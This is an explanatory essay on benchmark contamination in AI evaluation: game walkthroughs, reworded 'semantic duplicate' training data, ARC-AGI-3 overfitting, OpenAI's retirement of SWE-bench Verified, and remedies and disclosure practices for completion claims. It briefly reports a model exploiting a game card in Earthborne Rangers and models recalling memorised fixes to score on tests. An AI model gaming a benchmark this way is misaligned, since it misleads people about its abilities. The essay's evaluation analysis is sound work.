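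Developers try to filter test material out of their training text, mostly by looking for matching strings. The filter for GPT-3 looked for runs of 13 words shared with a test question, and the one for GPT-4 looked for 50 shared characters. This works on copies of exam questions. But a walkthrough is prose about the test, and may have hardly a sentence in common with it. FireRed is a program that produces pictures, so there is little text for a filter to match. (The Ace Attorney transcripts are an exception, since they reproduce the game's own script.)

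A walkthrough also differs from an answer key because the model still has to turn it into moves. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) defines contamination broadly, as any leak that hints at the right answer to at least one test item, so a walkthrough still counts. The paper also tests "masked" contamination, where the training text contains answers without the questions, which is fairly close to a guide that gives solutions without the screens. GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, summarised articles no better after training on the correct summaries alone, though training on full copies of the test did help. Current models are much better at connecting a fact to a situation, as Fable 5 did with the parcel, so this result may not apply to them.

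### Test questions in other words

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues measured how much of this indirect material a real training set contains and how it affects scores in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). They counted a training text as a "semantic duplicate" of a test question if it set the same task in other words, set a more general task that included it, or supplied the insight needed to solve it. Many walkthroughs would meet the last criterion.

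They used Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They took all the data from the later stages of training and a random 1% of the much larger first-stage data, about 260 GB in total. As in the Ace Attorney test, they compared texts by turning them into vectors. Similar vectors can just mean a similar topic, so they had Gemini 3 Flash judge a sample of the closest matches and a stronger model check the pairs it flagged. They also labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge rarely mistook an unrelated pair for a duplicate, but it missed up to 30% of some kinds of real duplicates, so the counts are probably too low.

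Every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate in the data. So did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. The standard filters combined removed only 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. The search also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported a score. The team has since fixed this.

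Next, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a test and measured its accuracy on both halves. Before this training, the model scored 66.0% on MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, and 46.4% on MBPP.

| Extra training on half the test | MuSR, that half | MuSR, other half | MBPP, that half | MBPP, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

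On MuSR, training on new stories with the same underlying logic helped the model as much as training on exact copies, and it improved just as much on mysteries it had not trained on. Training on texts that were only similar in topic made almost no difference. On ZebraLogic, however, training on reworded puzzles didn't help, and training on the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.

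Spiesberger and colleagues call the MuSR pattern "shallow generalization" because the model got better at the whole test but not at a related one. The evidence that it didn't get better at the related test is weak. That test was another set of mysteries, on which Olmo 3 scored 28% when random guessing would give about 24%, and a model that is nearly guessing may be too weak to show any improvement. On MBPP, the semantic duplicates also raised the score on a related programming test from 55% to 67%, so the model seems to have learned something more general.

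These experiments used far more duplicates than training data would normally contain, so the researchers also tested a realistic proportion. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches for an MBPP problem were real duplicates, which is 4 in 10,000 (0.4 × 0.001). The researchers therefore made four reworded versions of each of 125 mysteries and mixed these 500 texts into a training set of 10,000. This raised accuracy on the other mysteries by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5, compared with training without duplicates.

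The amount of duplication was realistic for MBPP, but the search had found no duplicates of MuSR. Murder mysteries made up 5% of the training set because every mystery in the half had four duplicates. More than half of Olmo's advantage came from the clean version getting worse late in training. The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion weights. The study establishes that rewording gets past the usual filters and can raise scores by a lot, but it doesn't justify subtracting 10 points from a leading model's score, and its researchers warn against reading it as a debunking.

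Nobody has run the same experiment with walkthroughs. If the result carries over, a model that has read solutions to 24 of Infocom's text adventures might do better at the 25th, even if it has never read a guide to that one, because it has learned what kinds of puzzles the company's writers liked.

### Preparing for one game or for a type of game

Overfitting means preparing a system so closely for certain material that it does much worse on anything else. *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two kinds. In task-specific overfitting, a developer builds or trains a system with knowledge of particular games and then tests it on those games. Reading a FireRed walkthrough before playing FireRed has much the same effect. In domain-specific overfitting, a developer prepares a system for a whole type of game by training it on similar games or writing suitable strategies into the harness.

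Keeping the test games secret prevents task-specific overfitting but not domain-specific overfitting, because developers can produce similar games without seeing the secret ones. A model trained on millions of practice puzzles may already have solved one that closely resembles a secret puzzle.

The ARC Prize Foundation cites Gemini 3 Deep Think's use of colour codes as evidence that this happened with its first two tests. Models receive the coloured grids as numbers, with 3 standing for green and 6 for magenta. The model wasn't told which colours the numbers stood for, but it wrote in its reasoning, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

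Nothing about the number 3 suggests green. A model picking two different colours at random from the test's ten would get both right once in 90 tries, and it would first need a reason to think of colours. The model had evidently learned ARC's conventions, much as Fable 5 had learned the English names of towns it saw in Chinese. But the conventions are public, so this isn't evidence that the model had seen the secret puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) acknowledges that it doesn't know how much such familiarity raises scores, or whether any company intended it.

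The Foundation made ARC-AGI-3's private games unlike the public ones, and it also published a much smaller share of the benchmark than it had with ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one.

### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

Programming tests have the same problem with published solutions, and OpenAI has documented it in its own model. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, contains 500 real bugs and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the description and the code as it was before the fix, and its changes have to pass tests that it can't see. Companies routinely quoted their scores on the benchmark. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop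 reporting scores, and advised others to do the same.

One reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task, with up to 15 turns to vary its approach. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task in some cases. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce much of a task's description and fix from its identification number alone.

The other reason was faulty tests. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved reliably and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark. Often the hidden tests required something the description didn't mention. If a model could not legitimately pass any of these problems, its highest possible score would be about 84%, compared with the best score at the time of 80.9%.

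Recall helps more when tests are faulty. One task required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 included it after noting in its reasoning that it was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". OpenAI traces this to the project's release notes, which describe the change but don't show the code. This is much like reading a walkthrough, because the model had read a description of the solution and recalled the one detail it could not have inferred, but still had to write the program.

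Games have puzzles like this too, such as the room in *Zork* where the player has to type "echo". Benchmark designers could reduce the value of recall by leaving out puzzles that people can rarely solve from what the game shows them. OpenAI didn't work out how many points recall had added to any model's score, so we can't use SWE-bench Verified to estimate the size of this effect.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, where its questioning had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. The best score on the test's public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted the recommendation less than five months after it was made, because of broken tasks rather than contamination. It estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken"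 tests* dates the retraction to 8 July.

### What each remedy buys

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it costs | Why it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Reading the solutions online | Outsiders can't inspect the tasks | Each evaluation shows the tasks to another company |
| Generated tasks | Recalling a particular task | It suits only tasks a program can create and mark | Developers can generate practice tasks too |
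| Obscure game | Recalling detailed strategy | Someone has to adapt the game for models | The benchmark makes the game better known |
| Masked names | Recall prompted by a name | Rewording may change the difficulty | Better models recognise the plot or structure |
| Release after the training cutoff | Recalling guides to that game | Each new game needs its own harness and human scores | The next model trains on the guides |
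| A guide for every model | Unequal access to the solution | The score no longer measures discovery | Scores approach the maximum |

Private test sets depend on trust. ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to keep any data from its tests, but it admits that some tasks may leak over time and plans a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. Even a small risk adds up over many evaluations. If we assume, for illustration, that each evaluation has a 2% chance of leaking the tasks, the chance of at least one leak in 50 evaluations is 64%.

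The Foundation also watches the difference between scores on public and private tasks. Models normally do better on public tasks, which they may have trained on, so a shrinking gap can be a sign that the private tasks have leaked. Interpreting the gap requires knowing which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* described the public games as easier, but the Foundation's current testing policy describes them as harder than the private games it uses for companies' models. If the policy is right, a leak would widen the gap instead.

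Generated tasks are easy to replace. For Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a program plays six random moves for each side, and a chess engine set to a random strength finishes the game. The same engine at full strength then searches the game for a position where the weaker version missed the single best move, and the program discards positions where that move is an obvious capture. About five simulated games yield one usable puzzle. Two strong human players got 75% of a sample right, while the best model in December 2025 scored under 40% on the full set.

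A model can't have read the answers to newly generated positions. It has still read a vast amount about chess, so the test measures whether it can apply that knowledge, not whether it could work out chess for itself. Epoch AI has published the generator, which lets anyone check the method but also lets developers produce unlimited practice material. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* uses much the same method with a game that Epoch won't name, and Epoch withholds the prompt, examples and transcripts. That would make it harder for developers to practise for the test, but readers have to take its quality on trust.

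Unlike a small generated puzzle, an obscure commercial game offers hours of varied play that professional designers have made interesting. Epoch AI chose *Earthborne Rangers* partly for that reason. But the company's reports now discuss how models play it, including the card that GPT-6 Astra exploited, and future models may read them. Banning the card helped in that case. Benchmark designers should also check how obscure a game is. Ashok and colleagues used a simple method in their Pokémon quiz, sending each question separately with only the name of the game. Asking matched questions this way about a famous game and its obscure relative shows roughly how much less a model knows about the obscure one.

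Masking names, as *lmgame-Bench* did for Ace Attorney, is probably the easiest remedy, but the MuSR experiment suggests it's a weak one. A model that learned as much from retold mysteries as from the originals would presumably also benefit from a familiar plot with new names.

Release dates are easy to check, but *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which tests models on newly published text, concludes from earlier research that recent publication alone doesn't make a test free of contamination. A new release can repeat old material, as *Slay the Spire 2* did by keeping three characters from the first game. Guides to the game were also online within months. Using a new game therefore works best when the model is tested soon after release, and comparing that model with a later one on the same game would favour the later one.

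The last remedy is to assume that solutions will leak and give them to every model. In ordinary benchmarks, researchers do this by training each model on the same practice material before the test, so that earlier exposure matters less. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that the results then depend heavily on which material the researchers choose, and that experts may have to write it at considerable expense. For games, it is easier to put a guide in the prompt, as TextQuests did with Infocom's hints. A leak can't spoil this kind of test. It measures how well a model carries out known solutions, which is useful to know, but it gives little evidence of whether the model could have found them. Once most models can finish the game with the guide, the test also no longer shows which are better.

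No single remedy is sufficient, so it makes sense to combine them. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting the score on a second test from the same field, where the model already performs well above chance. If only the score on the original test rises, the model has probably learned the test rather than the skill. A game benchmark could do this by pairing each famous game with an unfamiliar one of similar difficulty, and replacing the unfamiliar game every year.

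### What a completion claim should disclose

Most announcements that a model has finished a game come from a single run outside any benchmark, so none of these safeguards apply. A reader could still judge the claim fairly well if the announcement included:

- the exact version of the game, where the run started and what counted as finishing;
- the model, the date its training data ends, and whether the developer deliberately trained it on this game or similar ones;
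- the full harness and prompts, including anything read from the game's memory;
- whether the model could reach the web, a wiki or the source code, with a record of what it opened;
- every attempt, including the failures, and every change anyone made during a run;
- the complete log, with the screens the model saw and what it wrote at each step;
- the model's answers to a quiz about the game, taken before the run and without the screen.

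Reporting a score without its harness can badly mislead people. When GPT-6 Astra came out, many outlets compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the previous model's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the two scores came from different harnesses and that the fair comparison was between 62.7% and 7.8%. TNW had itself printed the misleading comparison. ARC Prize now labels every score with the harness used.

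*jy-crpg-bench*, a test based on a long role-playing game, instructs models not to go online for walkthroughs. The rule is sensible, but readers need the network log to know whether a model followed it. Neither the rule nor the log covers what the model read in training.

Hobbyists can supply almost everything on the list, but only the developer has the details of training. A developer's claim that it did not train on walkthroughs would be hard to believe for any model trained on the general web. It could instead search its training data for pages about the game and publish how many it finds, along with a few of the closest matches. It would have to search by meaning, since string matching would miss most of these pages. Spiesberger and colleagues propose a small, openly available model for recognising semantic duplicates, and something similar could identify walkthroughs. The search would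 take very little compute compared with training the model.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Some tests have no published solution at all. If a mathematical problem is open, nobody has written down an answer for a model to recall. (Someone does have to check that it really is open, since a solution may be sitting in an obscure paper.)

AI has solved many such problems in 2026 and had begun to produce new scientific results before that. ARC Prize cites a new result in quantum physics that the physicist Steve Hsu published in late 2025. It came from an AI system that repeatedly proposed ideas and checked them.

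These results refute the general claim that language models can only retrieve solutions from their training data. The models did use definitions and techniques they had read, as human mathematicians do, but that is know-how in the sense used earlier for games, and they had no walkthrough.

A correct proof of an open problem is also easier to interpret than a finished game. The solution had to be discovered, so the only question left is how much people helped.

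Solving open mathematics problems doesn't show how a model won a particular game, because a model that can work out a solution may still use one it already knows, just as a mathematician looks up a known theorem. The models that solved those problems also may not be the ones that played the games. And writing a proof doesn't require finding the gap in a ledge from a screenshot, which is where Fable 5 got stuck in Pokémon Crystal.
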